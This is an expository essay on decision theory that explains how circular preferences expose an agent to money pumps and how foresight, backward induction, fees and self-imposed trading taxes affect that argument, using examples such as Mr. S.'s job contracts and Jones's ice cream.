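# Circular preferences, money pumps and Schelling fences when an agent foresees its own trades

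## How three job contracts turn a preference cycle into a money pump

Decision theory studies what an agent should choose, given what the agent wants and believes. It usually assumes that a rational agent's preferences, or judgements that one option is better than another, rank the options from best to worst. Circular preferences give no such ranking. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no best option among the three, and seems willing to pay for a series of trades that ends with the option they started from. Decision theorists call such a series a money pump. Since the 1950s, many have taken it to show that circular preferences are irrational, while others reply that anyone with a little foresight would refuse to trade.

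The example that started the discussion concerns an academic job. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, described a Mr. S., to whom a cynical department head offers a choice of three posts. They credited the idea to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The posts are:

- A, a full professorship at $5,000 a year
- B, an associate professorship at $5,500
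- C, an assistant professorship at $6,000

Mr. S. prefers A to B because the prestige of the higher rank outweighs a $500 difference in salary. He prefers B to C for the same reason. But he prefers C to A because the difference in salary is then $1,000, which is enough to outweigh rank. If X ≻ Y means the agent prefers X to Y, his preferences are A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A.

In the 1955 version, the department head sells Mr. S. the associate post for $25 and then the full professorship for another $25. Mr. S. starts to leave, content, and the story ends when the head calls him back to suggest the assistant post. In Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the professor pays for every swap in the cycle. He starts with contract A. The dean tells him that C pays a lot more and makes the swap for $20. The dean then points out that B carries more prestige than C for only slightly less money, and later that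 A compares with B in the same way.

| Trade | Gives up | Receives | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | $20 |
| 2 | C | B | $40 |
| 3 | B | A | $60 |

The professor now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean is already nodding towards C.

### What a cycle is, and why it causes trouble

A preference here is one agent's comparison of two things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes strict preference, where the agent puts X above Y, from indifference, where the agent counts them as equally good. Nobody can strictly prefer X to Y and also Y to X. Most theorists also require transitivity, which means that anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z must also prefer X to Z. Mr. S. violates transitivity because he has A ≻ B and B ≻ C, which together require A ≻ C, but he has C ≻ A.

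Mr. S. makes his choices at different moments, so he might merely have changed his mind between them, and each choice could follow from a ranking without a cycle. Davidson and colleagues saw this difficulty and treated preferences as lasting dispositions, for which particular choices are only evidence. If Mr. S. had revised his view of A and C along the way, they would withdraw their verdict against him. Gustafsson accordingly keeps the agent's preferences fixed from the first offer to the last. He doesn't think that letting the agent revise them would help the defender of cycles, since an agent who has to give up the cycle to keep his money has conceded the argument.

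The 1955 paper's main charge against Mr. S. is that he can't make a rational choice, and this charge doesn't depend on bribes. The paper defines a rational choice as one where the agent prefers no other available option to the one chosen, but whichever job Mr. S. takes, he prefers another. Gustafsson even doubts that the department head's haggling was meant to show a loss rather than the regret that would follow any choice.

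In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Wlodek Rabinowicz answers that charge by pointing out that a preference between two things settles a choice between them but need not settle a choice among three. A person with a cycle might still find one or all of the three jobs acceptable when choosing from the full list. Rabinowicz calls such a cycle benign, and calls a cycle vicious when no rational choice from the full list exists. The money pump still works against a benign cycle because the dean offers only two contracts at a time, and the agent's preferences settle each of those choices. A benign cycle is therefore as exposed to the pump as a vicious one.

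### The fee, and preferring with a margin

The fee is what a trade costs the agent. A pump needs a fee above zero, or nobody loses anything, and small enough that the agent still wants to trade. To keep track of it, write A⁻ for the same thing as A except that the agent has paid a small amount. The agent prefers A to A⁻, and still prefers A⁻ to B:

A ≻ A⁻ ≻ B

In Gustafsson's formal version of the pump, the first two trades are free and the agent pays only in the last. The agent trades A for C, C for B, and B for A⁻, a worse version of A. Money is only a convenient way to make A worse. If the agent doesn't care about money, an hour of lost time or a little discomfort would do, as long as A⁻ is certainly worse than A in some respect the agent cares about and the same in every other.

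The reason to suppose that such an A⁻ exists is that anyone who strictly prefers A to B prefers it by some margin, however thin, and so would give up something to get it. Without this assumption, a defender of cycles could say that the agent has all three preferences but would never pay a cent to satisfy any of them, though it would be odd to call those preferences strict. The assumption is harder to defend for an agent who cares only about things that come in indivisible units, such as the smallest coin, because even the least possible payment might be too much. Gustafsson answers that the exploiter can charge a chance of losing the coin instead of the coin itself. The exploiter then collects only some of the time but still risks nothing.

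Running the pump for longer takes a stronger assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tells the story with a stamp collector who pays 10 cents per swap, and notes that the margin must survive whatever the collector has already paid. Rabinowicz writes the condition for a single circle with a fee at every trade. In the letters used here, with ε for the fee, it is

A − 3ε ≻ B − 2ε ≻ C − ε ≻ A

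where "A − 3ε" stands for having A after three payments. The academic example meets this condition comfortably. Suppose the professor sets the bribes against the first year's salary. Moving from A to C then gains $980 in place of $1,000, and each step back up in rank costs $520 in place of $500. The condition holds if $980 is still enough to outweigh two steps of rank and $520 still too little to outweigh one. These gaps are also the same on the second circle and on the tenth, because the dean charges the same $20 each time and earlier bribes lower both sides of every comparison equally. A professor who was running out of money might of course begin to see things differently. For the argument, one circle is enough.

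### How a sensible person could come to have a cycle

The money pump matters because a person doesn't have to be very confused to have circular preferences. Ordinary ways of comparing things can produce them.

In Gustafsson's example, a coffee drinker chooses between a cup with one lump of sugar (A), one with two (B) and one with three (C). The drinker can't taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, and prefers less sugar for health reasons when the taste is the same. So A ≻ B and B ≻ C. But the drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and has a sweet tooth, so C ≻ A.

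The drinker chooses by taste and uses health to break ties. Health alone would give a clear ranking. Taste alone wouldn't produce a cycle either, because the drinker would prefer three lumps to one but be indifferent between two lumps and either other amount. The cycle arises because the drinker uses health to choose between amounts one lump apart and taste to choose between one lump and three.

George Schumm's example of Christmas ornaments involves no ordering of standards. Three boxes, A, B and C, each hold a red, a green and a blue ball. The buyer cares about the shade of each colour but can't distinguish shades that are very close. A's red is visibly nicer than B's, but C's red lies between them and looks the same as either. The greens and blues follow the same pattern with the boxes rotated, so B's ball is visibly nicer than C's in one of those colours, and C's is visibly nicer than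 A's in the other.

| Comparison | Red | Green | Blue | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | A's is nicer | no visible difference | no visible difference | A ≻ B |
| B with C | no visible difference | B's is nicer | no visible difference | B ≻ C |
| C with A | no visible difference | no visible difference | C's is nicer | C ≻ A |

The buyer prefers one box to another if it is better in some colour and no worse in any other. This rule is hard to fault, and it never requires one colour to outweigh another. Rabinowicz regards it as a much less contentious source of cycles than the better-known majority rule, under which the agent prefers whichever option wins on most criteria. Majority rule can produce striking cycles, though. In his example with a hundred options and a hundred criteria, each option from the second onward beats the one before it on ninety-nine criteria, yet the first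 also beats the hundredth on ninety-nine.

In both the coffee and ornament examples, differences too small to matter individually matter when two are added together. The same is arguably true for Mr. S., although his eyesight and palate are fine. He treats $500 as too little to matter against one step in rank, but $1,000 as enough to matter against two. Examples like these make it believable that real people have cyclic preferences. They leave open whether an ideally rational agent would, since the cycle could be blamed on the drinker's dull palate or the buyer's limited eyesight.

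### Decision trees and kinds of chooser

The dean's scheme spreads the professor's choices over time, and each trade looks fine by itself while the series goes badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the name "dynamic choice problem" to any situation of this shape. The usual way to set one out is a decision tree, which for Gustafsson's formal version of the pump looks like this:

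```
choice 1 --accept--> choice 2 --accept--> choice 3 --accept--> A⁻
   |                    |                    |
 refuse               refuse               refuse
   |                    |                    |
   A                    C                    B
```

The tree reads from left to right. At each choice point, the agent accepts or refuses an offer, and the letter at the end of each branch shows what the agent ends up holding. The agent ends up with A if it refuses the first offer, and with C if it accepts the first and refuses the second. The tree includes every offer that could come, even those the agent may never reach.

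Two agents with the same preferences may choose differently in the same decision tree, depending on whether they are myopic, sophisticated or resolute. A myopic chooser judges each trade as if it were the only one. Gustafsson's professor chooses this way, prefers each contract offered to the one held, and so accepts all three trades and ends up with A⁻. A sophisticated chooser predicts what they would choose later and takes that into account now. A resolute chooser adopts a plan at the start and follows it, even where they would otherwise have chosen differently.

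Having a plan does not by itself protect the agent. Gustafsson also describes a naive chooser, who picks an acceptable outcome from all those in the tree and starts towards it without considering whether they will follow through. Because the cycle leaves no best outcome, he supplies a weaker rule, which rejects an outcome only if some rival is preferred both to it and to everything it is preferred to. Suppose, plausibly, that the agent prefers C to A⁻ as well as to A. Then the rule rejects only A⁻, because A is preferred both to A⁻ and to B, the only outcome that A⁻ is preferred to. The naive professor may therefore aim for B and make the first two trades. At the third choice, the professor holds B and can no longer get A, but is offered A⁻, prefers it to B, and pays to trade.

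The sophisticated chooser uses backward induction, which means working out the last choice first, then each earlier choice in light of the later ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) works through a standard example. Ulysses must sail past the island of the Sirens, whose song makes sailors want to stay there. He first chooses whether to have the crew tie him to the mast or to sail unrestrained. If he sails unrestrained, he will have to choose again after hearing the song, between staying on the island and continuing home. Before setting out, he would most like to hear the song unrestrained and then go home. Next best is to get home after the humiliation of being tied up, and worst is to stay on the island for good.

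Ulysses considers the second choice first. He predicts that if he sails unrestrained, the song will make him stay on the island. This rules out his favourite outcome, which is to sail unrestrained and then go home. His first choice is therefore between life on the island and an undignified voyage home, and he has himself tied up. A naive Ulysses would sail unrestrained, intending to go home, but would stay on the island.

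Ulysses's case differs from a money pump because the song changes what he wants, so his earlier and later selves want different things. The professor has the same three preferences at every choice, and only the pair of contracts on offer changes. Backward induction works the same way in both cases, and it relies on the agent correctly predicting their own later choices.

### Two claims in one argument

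Rabinowicz separates two claims that are conflated in the traditional argument against circular preferences. The first, which he calls Exploitability, is that someone can use an agent with circular preferences as a money pump, leading the agent through a series of paid exchanges back to the starting point with less money. The second, which he calls Irrationality, is that this vulnerability shows the preferences to be irrational.

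A critic can reject either Exploitability or Irrationality. Someone who thinks a foresighted agent would stop trading in time rejects Exploitability, which leaves Irrationality without support. Someone else might grant that the agent will lose money but deny that the preferences are at fault, because a person can have good reasons for an attitude that turns out to be expensive. Rabinowicz accepts Exploitability but doubts Irrationality, while Gustafsson defends both. Those who accept the whole argument treat the lost money mainly as a symptom. In *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, Levy (2014) ultimately rejects the argument but explains their view that Mr. S.'s preferences are defective, that his readiness to pay is a sign of the defect, and that he would have the defect even if he never met a dishonest department head.

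A loss counts as a sign of bad preferences only if it has no other cause, and the obvious alternative is ignorance. People with perfectly rational preferences lose money every day to someone who knows more than they do, for instance by buying a car whose faults only the seller knows about. Rabinowicz therefore requires that the agent know at least as much as the would-be exploiter, including any plan the exploiter is following. Gustafsson builds the same condition into his definition. A money-pump argument has to show that otherwise rational agents would pay for something they already had for free, even if they knew the whole series of offers from the start.

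The story of the dean doesn't meet this condition. All three contracts are on the desk from the start, but the dean offers one swap at a time. When the professor pays the first $20, the professor can't know that the dean will offer B next, or will later offer A again for a price. In a fair test of the professor's preferences, the dean would announce all three offers, their order and their cost before taking any money.

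## An agent who foresees three losing trades

Once the dean has announced all three offers, the professor can see where they lead, and the natural reply to the money pump is that nobody who saw this would make the first trade. The arithmetic is easier to follow with divisible goods. Suppose an agent owns one sack of A, and a merchant will swap each good for the next at a charge of 5 per cent, so a full sack of one good buys 0.95 of a sack of the next. The agent would accept as little as 0.9, so each swap looks like a good deal by itself.

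| Trade | Gives up | Receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 A | 0.95 C |
| 2 | 0.95 C | 0.9025 B |
| 3 | 0.9025 B | 0.857 A |

A myopic chooser makes all three trades and loses about a seventh of its A. If the merchant kept trading, the chooser would repeat the cycle, and after ten cycles it would have about a fifth of a sack left.

An agent with foresight does this calculation before the first trade. It expects to swap C for B and then B for A, so it sees the first offer as trading a whole sack of A for 0.857 of one. It prefers more A to less, so it refuses. It would also refuse if the charge were a flat penny per trade, because it would end up with the same A and three pennies less.

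Frederic Schick's *Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps* (1986) contains the version of this reply that later writers usually quote. Schick wrote that someone who sees what is coming can reject the offer and stop the pump, and "need not act as if he wore blinders". Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, calls this the foresight response. In his example, Jones prefers vanilla ice cream to chocolate, chocolate to strawberry, and strawberry to vanilla. She has a pint of vanilla. The seller, Mr Whippee, tells her that he will take her round the three flavours many times, and lets her name the price as long as she pays something. Jones reasons that she will end up with vanilla either way, but will keep her money only if she refuses the first trade, so she refuses.

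Schick's words also fit a less drastic policy of stopping after a trade or two, since he adds that a person may notice the pump at work and refuse to pay for any further deals. An agent that stops after one trade has C, which it prefers to the A it would have kept by refusing at the start.

### Solving the three offers from the end

Backward induction determines where the agent stops, provided the agent knows how many offers there are and that a refusal ends them. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) applies this reasoning to the pump with a single payment at the last trade. The result is the same with the merchant's 5 per cent.

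The analysis starts with the third choice, where the agent holds 0.9025 B and the merchant offers 0.857 A for it. No choice comes after this one, so the agent only has to compare these two amounts. The rate is 0.95 A per B, and the agent would have taken 0.9, so it accepts.

At the second choice the agent holds 0.95 C, and the merchant offers 0.9025 B for it. The agent would rather have that much B than its C, but it has just worked out that it would then trade the B for 0.857 A. It prefers C to A even in equal amounts, and it has more C than it would get of A, so it refuses.

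At the first choice, the agent holds a full sack of A, and the merchant offers 0.95 C for it. This time the agent knows it would keep the C, because it would refuse the next offer. It would have taken even 0.9 C, so it accepts.

The agent therefore makes one trade and keeps 0.95 C. It has paid one fee for something it wanted, and no one has pumped it. It stops there because it prefers C to what further trading would bring, so in this case it doesn't need a Schelling fence, such as a limit of one trade set in advance.

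The argument for refusing at the outset is wrong because it assumes that the agent looks ahead only at the first choice. On that assumption, the agent, once holding C, will swap it for B as if no third offer existed. But the agent can look ahead again at the second choice, and when it does, it keeps C. Rabinowicz, in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books*, reports the philosopher Isaac Levi's observation that at the first choice the agent can only predict its later choices, not control them. The decision tree has four outcomes, but the agent can bring about only two of them by what it does now: A if it refuses and 0.95 C if it accepts. The argument for refusing compares A with 0.857 A, an outcome that wouldn't happen.

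An agent that thinks clearly now, but expects to reason badly once trading starts and accept whatever the merchant offers, should refuse the first trade and keep its sack. For this agent, accepting the first trade really would lead to 0.857 A. It resembles Ulysses, except that it expects its reasoning to lapse rather than its desires to change.

Rabinowicz also describes preferences under which even a fully sophisticated chooser makes no trade. Suppose the agent would rather have A after three payments than C after one. It would then accept the second and third trades if it reached them, so it refuses the first, foreseeing that it would end up back at A with three payments lost. These preferences would be strange, because they contain a second cycle inside the first, A ≻ A⁻ ≻ C ≻ A, where A⁻ is A with some money missing. Rabinowicz thinks it reasonable to assume that the agent does not have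 such preferences, but shows that it escapes the pump either way.

### Why the agent never completes a circle

Rabinowicz proves two results that extend beyond three offers. They cover any number of goods in the cycle and any number of planned trips around it, as long as the offers end when the agent refuses one.

A sophisticated chooser never finishes with something it likes less than what it started with. Before making the first trade, it correctly predicts where that trade will lead, and it trades only if it prefers that outcome to keeping what it has.

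This leaves open whether the agent might take a long and expensive route to something it likes better. The second result is that it always stops before completing the first circle. Suppose an agent with the usual three goods makes five trades. Starting from A, it passes through C, B, A and C again and finishes with B, having paid five times. But it already held B after the second trade, when it had paid only twice, and it could have kept B by refusing the next offer. It knew that continuing would bring it back to B after three more payments, and it prefers to keep its money, so it would have refused. Therefore, it would not make five trades.

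The same reasoning rules out any longer series. Suppose the cycle has n goods, each trade costs ε, and the agent would make m trades, where m is at least n. It would finish with a good it had already held on its first pass through the cycle. If this was the i-th good it held, counting the one it started with, it had paid (i − 1)ε by then. Since i is at most n, this is less than the mε it ends up paying, so it would have done better to stop when it first held that good.

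The proof assumes that the agent knows its own preferences and expects them to last. It also assumes that the agent is never indifferent between two branches, because backward induction gives no prediction when there is a tie. Under these assumptions, the result considerably weakens the traditional argument. Edward McClennen, who thinks resolute choice is a better policy than backward induction, had already granted in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) that backward induction is enough to stop the pump. Rabinowicz corrected some small mistakes in McClennen's version and agreed with his conclusion.

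### Odd and even numbers of offers

In a cycle of three goods, the agent makes one trade and then stops if the number of possible offers is odd, and makes no trades if it is even.

As shown above, the agent makes one trade when there are three offers. Suppose the merchant also announces a fourth, which would let the agent swap its 0.857 A for 0.815 C. The table shows the agent's choices, worked out backward from this last offer.

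| Choice | Holds | Offered | Ends with if it accepts | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.857 A | 0.815 C | 0.815 C | accept |
| 3 | 0.9025 B | 0.857 A | 0.815 C | refuse |
| 2 | 0.95 C | 0.9025 B | 0.9025 B | accept |
| 1 | 1 A | 0.95 C | 0.9025 B | refuse |

With four offers, the agent would accept the second if it got that far, and would end up with B. It prefers A to B, so it refuses the first offer and keeps its sack.

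The agent's answer alternates with the number of offers left because of the shape of the cycle. One trade takes the agent to something it prefers to what it has, but two take it to something it likes less, since two trades from A lead to B, and A ≻ B. So the agent accepts a trade only if that trade will be its last. When one offer remains, it accepts. When two remain, it refuses, because accepting would lead to a second trade. When three remain, it accepts, because it would refuse the next offer.

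Jones's refusal is right half the time. Mr Whippee makes three offers in each round of flavours, so ten rounds contain thirty offers and eleven contain thirty-three. If he has announced ten rounds, she should refuse at the start, as Dougherty has her do. If he has announced eleven, she should take the strawberry and then stop. He gets at most one small payment from her in either case.

The pattern also means that an offer the agent would never reach can leave it worse off by its own preferences. The agent finishes with 0.95 C when it faces three offers, but with A, which it likes less, when it faces four. It would therefore pay the merchant a little to withdraw the fourth offer.

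Longer cycles don't follow this rule. In a cycle of four goods, the good two trades ahead is not next to the agent's own, so the cycle does not determine which of the two the agent prefers. If it prefers the one two trades ahead, it will make both trades when the merchant has two to offer. Rabinowicz's result still applies, and the agent stops before returning to its original good, but where it stops depends on preferences that the cycle does not determine.

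Backward induction may also become less trustworthy as the list of offers grows. The agent must predict that it would choose rationally at every later choice, including those it could reach only by first choosing irrationally. Critics ask why an agent that had already made one mistake should be sure of not making another. Rabinowicz points out that this worry can't affect the three-offer pump. There, only the third choice requires an earlier mistake to reach, and because it is the last, the agent has no later choices to predict when it makes it.

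The four-offer case is less secure. An agent at the second choice has already gone wrong by accepting the first offer. If it took this as a sign that it would accept every later offer too, it would expect to finish with 0.815 C by continuing, and so would stop with 0.95 C. But an agent that foresaw this at the first choice would have good reason to accept the first offer after all. Rabinowicz replies that in a fairly short pump, an agent with firm confidence in its method could regard the slip as an isolated error. That seems fair for four offers. It is harder to accept for Mr Whippee's thirty, because Jones would have to go on trusting her judgement at imagined points that she could reach only by misjudging things repeatedly. She can, however, rely on Mr Whippee letting her stop whenever she likes.

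### Whether a cyclic agent can compare the start with the finish

All of this assumes that the agent can compare outcomes several trades apart, and a sceptic may doubt that an agent with a cycle can do so. The agent could compare the full sack of A at the start with the 0.857 of a sack at the end by following the trades. It prefers C to the A it replaces, B to that C, and the smaller amount of A to that B, so the finish seems better than the start. It could also compare the two amounts of A directly, and then the finish is plainly worse. The two methods agree for an agent with an ordinary ranking but disagree for one with a cycle, and the sceptic sees no reason to suppose that an agent with a cycle will use the direct comparison. A machine that accepts any swap that looks like an improvement at the time would keep trading around the cycle, however well it could forecast the result.

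The reply is that the agent's preference for more A over less is as much its own as its preference for C over A. When accepting an offer would lead to less A, the agent has no reason to ignore the first preference and act on the second. The machine in the sceptic's example has a forecast but chooses myopically without using it, and nobody claims that foresight protects an agent that ignores it.

Backward induction also requires only comparisons between pairs of outcomes, which is less than the sceptic supposes. The agent doesn't have to rate outcomes on an overall scale, which it couldn't do with cyclic preferences. With three offers, it compares 0.857 A with 0.9025 B, then 0.95 C with 0.857 A, then 0.95 C with 1 A, and it has a definite preference in each case.

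The sceptic has a point about choices with more than two options, but the standard pump does not include any. If the merchant offered B and C together and let the agent take either or keep A, backward induction could not continue without a rule for choosing among all three.

A related objection is that an agent that refuses such trades can't really have circular preferences, because its true preferences are the ones it acts on and it never trades all the way round the cycle. At the second choice it declines 0.9025 B for its 0.95 C, so it may not prefer B to C at that rate. But a choice reveals a preference between two things only if the agent is choosing between them. At the second choice, the agent is choosing between C and the A it would finish with after the third trade. If the merchant withdrew the third offer at that moment, the agent would take the B at once.

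### Preferring a thing and swapping for it

The traditional money pump treats preferring one item to another as the same thing as being willing to trade for it, but the two can differ even for people with orderly preferences. Suppose someone prefers a car to a bicycle and a bicycle to a canoe. They own a bicycle, and the only person selling a car will accept nothing but a canoe in exchange. The sensible course is to swap the bicycle for the canoe and then the canoe for the car. The first swap goes against their preferences, but it doesn't show that they like canoes better than bicycles, because they accept the canoe only as a step toward getting the car.

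A planner can also refuse to trade for something better if the trade leads to something worse, as the agent does when it keeps C. Someone who prefers B to C ranks B higher, but won't necessarily swap C for B whenever they can. The usual account of the money pump assumes, without saying so, that they will, and so describes an agent that can't plan.

Going round a circle is also not obviously bad. Someone might enjoy living in Chicago, then New York, then San Francisco, then Chicago again, and think the fares were worth paying. If the professor also enjoyed changing jobs, the $60 would have bought that enjoyment.

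This second point can be answered, because the pump is aimed at preferences about what the agent has at the end, and we can choose goods that make that clear. Suppose the dean's three contracts are all for the coming academic year, and the professor trades them over the summer. Teaching doesn't start until the autumn, and the professor cares only about which contract is in force then and how much money is left. A professor who trades from A to C to B and back to A has gained nothing on the way, and has $60 less than if they had never traded. As long as past trades don't affect how the professor compares the contracts, this is a real loss, and the professor can't use the traveller's defence.

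The point about planning still holds despite this answer, since the professor can plan over the summer as well as anyone. But the right plan depends on the offers as much as on the preferences. Because the preferences are circular, the professor has no best contract to aim for and ends up with C or A depending on whether the number of offers is odd or even. This gives the other side some room to respond, because the dean decides how many offers to make and can leave the number to chance.

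Suppose that after each trade the dean rolls a die, makes the next offer only on a six, and stops for good if the professor refuses. Neither of them knows how many offers there will be, so the dean has no advantage in information. The professor holds A, and the dean offers C. Accepting gives the professor a five in six chance of keeping C and a one in six chance of being tempted further. Unless the professor dislikes B much more than they like C, accepting looks worthwhile, and so does accepting each later offer, for the same reason. After the first trade, two sixes in a row bring the professor back to A with three payments gone, which happens one time in thirty-six. The professor foresaw this risk and thought it worth taking. But people without circular preferences also lose some of the good bets they make, so an occasional loss of this kind is weaker evidence against the professor's preferences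 than a certain loss would be.

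## How the size of the trading fee changes the result

Suppose the merchant charges a fee other than 5 per cent, while the goods and the agent's preferences stay the same. The agent is still indifferent between one unit of any good and 0.9 units of the next, so a myopic chooser accepts any fee below 10 per cent and refuses any above it.

If each trade returns a fraction r of a unit, a circle of three trades leaves the agent with r³ of what it had.

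| Fee per trade | Left after one circle | Left after 15 trades | Left after 45 trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.970 | 0.860 | 0.636 |
| 5% | 0.857 | 0.463 | 0.099 |
| just under 10% | 0.729 | 0.206 | 0.009 |
| over 10% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent loses about 3 per cent per circle at the lowest fee, 14 per cent at the middle one and 27 per cent just below the 10 per cent limit. Above that limit, the merchant earns nothing because the agent refuses even the first trade.

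The agent's margin therefore limits its loss in one circle to about 27 per cent, but doesn't limit its total loss over many circles. A merchant with time for only a few trades would charge just under 10 per cent and get half the sack in seven trades. At 1 per cent, getting half takes sixty-nine trades, but the agent is less likely to notice, especially if several merchants take turns over the years.

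The three margins needn't be equal. Suppose the agent would give up 10 per cent to move from A to C, but only 2 per cent on each of the other trades. With a uniform 5 per cent fee, the agent trades A for 0.95 C and then stops, because it won't pay 5 per cent to move to B. To complete the circle, the merchant must charge less than 2 per cent throughout or set a separate fee for each trade. With separate fees, a full circle can cost the agent at most about 14 per cent.

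### A share of the goods or a flat sum

A proportional fee shrinks with the agent's stock. At 5 per cent, the first circle takes 0.143 of a sack and the tenth takes less than 0.04, so the agent never loses the whole sack.

Now suppose each trade costs a flat penny, and the agent cares far less about a penny than about which good it has. Trading doesn't reduce the goods, and each full circle costs three pennies. A myopic chooser with $10 makes a thousand trades, or 333 circles plus one more trade. It ends with a full sack of C and no money.

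A flat fee paid in goods takes a larger share of the agent's remaining stock with each trade. If the merchant takes 0.05 of a sack each time, the first fee is 5 per cent of the agent's one sack. After ten trades the agent has half a sack left, so the next fee would be 10 per cent of it, and the agent no longer has a reason to trade. If the merchant takes only 0.01 of a sack each time, the agent reaches that point after ninety trades, with a tenth of a sack left. A merchant who charges the smaller flat fee therefore takes more in total, but needs more trades to do it.

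### Why one payment per circle is enough

In Gustafsson's version of the pump, the agent pays only on the last trade. At 5 per cent, that leaves it with 0.95 A after a circle, compared with 0.857 A after three payments. The most the merchant can take per circle falls from 27 per cent to 10 per cent. The argument is unaffected, because it depends on the agent paying some amount, however small, for something it could have kept for free. Gustafsson also builds a pump from one-cent steps that costs the agent over a million dollars.

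Charging the fee only once also lets the seller exploit more agents. *Money pumping*, a post on the axioms of decision theory, points out that only one trade in the circle has to be an improvement for the agent, who may be indifferent about the others, because the seller can charge the whole fee on that one trade. For example, a coffee drinker who goes by taste alone has no cycle of strict preferences, but might be indifferent about swapping three lumps for two, and two for one, and then pay to get three lumps back. An indifferent person may decline to swap, so the seller would add a trinket worth less than the fee to each of the free trades.

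A seller can't make money from an agent with no margin. *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump* describes an agent that picks A over B in every direct choice and would trade around the circle any number of times for free, but won't pay even the smallest sum to do so. According to the post, charging a tiny chance of a dollar instead may not help, because someone has to generate that chance physically, and there is a limit to how many coins anyone can flip.

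Such preferences make sense if the agent cares about money first and uses the cycle only to break ties. But real trades also take time and effort. If the agent puts saving them ahead of the cycle too, it will never trade, and its cycle will show only when choosing between two goods takes no money, time or effort. The post acknowledges that this agent is almost indistinguishable from one that values all three goods equally.

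### The fee when the agent looks ahead

At any uniform fee below 10 per cent, a sophisticated chooser who faces three announced offers makes one trade and stops. It therefore pays the fee only once and loses at most a tenth of a sack, while a myopic chooser could lose more than a quarter.

Unequal fees can change what the sophisticated chooser does. Suppose the merchant charges 5 per cent on the first two trades and 15 per cent on the third. At the third choice, the agent would hold 0.9025 B and refuse to trade it for 0.767 A, because it would want at least 0.812 A. Knowing that it would keep the B, it would accept the second offer. The first trade therefore leads to 0.9025 B, which the agent likes less than a full sack of A, so it refuses at the start. With a 5 per cent fee on every trade, it would have made the first trade and then stopped, so the higher third fee loses the merchant that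 sale.

In Rabinowicz's variant, the agent never starts trading, because it would rather have A with three fees paid than C with one. A small fee alone never produces this preference in the agent from the present example. That agent values 0.9 of a sack of C as much as a whole sack of A, so it prefers 0.95 C to a whole sack of A, and therefore to 0.857 A. Lowering the fee to 1 per cent only changes the comparison to 0.99 C against 0.97 A, and the agent still prefers C. The variant needs an agent with a second cycle.

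### Whether ordinary costs already protect people

Some people doubt that any of this happens outside thought experiments, because switching is expensive. Someone who compares flats on many features and ignores small differences may well have circular preferences, but they stay in whichever flat they took first because moving is expensive and leases are hard to break. They needn't be committing the sunk cost fallacy, which means letting money already spent influence a decision, because they can still avoid the cost of the next move.

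The agent trades only if its switching costs and the merchant's fee total less than 10 per cent. If switching costs are 8 per cent, the merchant can charge only a little under 2 per cent. If they are 12 per cent, the agent does not trade even when the merchant charges nothing.

However, a trading cost below the margin does harm even without a merchant. A myopic chooser who loses 8 per cent on every swap will still swap, and will lose 22 per cent of its goods in one trip round the cycle, though nobody profits. The protection also disappears for things that can be traded at almost no cost, such as the dean's contracts. So the claim probably holds for flats and cars, but not for anything that people can swap with a signature.

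Even where the argument from trading fees is right, it doesn't answer those who treat the lost money as a symptom of irrational preferences. Levy quotes the philosopher David Lewis on Dutch books, sets of bets that together guarantee a loss. Lewis agreed that few people offer such bets and that anyone can refuse them. But he thought a person open to a Dutch book has two contradictory opinions about the value of one transaction, which is irrational whether or not it is risky. By the same reasoning, an expensive removal van keeps the tenant from losing money but leaves the tenant's preferences circular.

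*Against Dutch Book Arguments* (2016) takes the opposite view, that anyone who objects to a cycle has to show that it costs more than it is worth. The mere possibility of a pump is no better a reason to give up circular preferences than the possibility of an attack is a reason to stay indoors for life. Suppose the agent has one chance in a hundred of meeting a merchant who will take it round the cycle once, charging 5 per cent a trade. Its expected loss is about 0.0014 of a sack, and if sorting out its preferences would cost more than that, it does better to leave them alone. This is a good answer to anyone who recommends consistency as a way to save money, but it doesn't affect Lewis's argument, which was not about saving money.

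### Taxing one's own trades

An agent that knows its preferences are circular could impose its own penalty on trading by treating every swap among A, B and C as worse than it looks by a fixed share. The penalty would exist only in the agent's deliberation, so no money would change hands.

With a tax of t, the agent accepts a trade only if r × (1 − t) is more than 0.9. A 5 per cent tax raises the lowest acceptable return from 0.9 to about 0.947, and reduces the most the agent can lose in a circle from 27 per cent to 15 per cent. A 10 per cent tax raises the lowest acceptable return to 1, so the agent refuses every trade that carries a fee and no merchant can profit from it.

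This safety also means that the taxed agent refuses some trades that would benefit it. Suppose a merchant offers 0.95 C for the agent's sack of A and will then leave for good. No money pump can follow, and the agent would be better off with the C by its own preferences, but it still refuses.

The agent could instead tax each swap only by the amount of A it expects to lose through later trades, so the tax would be zero when no later trade is coming. With three offers ahead, the tax on the first depends on what the agent will do afterwards. If it would make all three trades, it stands to lose 14 per cent of its A, and a tax of that size makes it refuse. If it would stop at C, it has no later loss, so the tax is zero. The agent has to use backward induction to find out which it would do, and by then it already knows that it should make one trade and stop. The tax is therefore useful mainly to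 an agent that can't rely on itself to do that reasoning.

In *On Money Pumps* (2001), the economists Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden set out two requirements that can be used to judge such rules. The first is invulnerability to money pumps. The second, which they call maximal opportunism, is roughly that an agent doesn't pass up gains for the sake of safety. An agent can always meet the first by refusing every trade. The flat 10 per cent tax comes close to this, and it fails the second. Cubitt and Sugden show that behaviour can meet both requirements while satisfying none of the standard assumptions about consistent choice. So an agent can avoid money pumps without ranking its options consistently or refusing all trades.

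### Whether a refusal shows different preferences

The taxed agent's behavior again raises the objection that an agent's true preferences are the ones it acts on. The agent swaps only at returns above 1, just as it would if it valued the three goods equally, and it turns down 0.95 sacks of C for its sack of A even when it will get no later offers.

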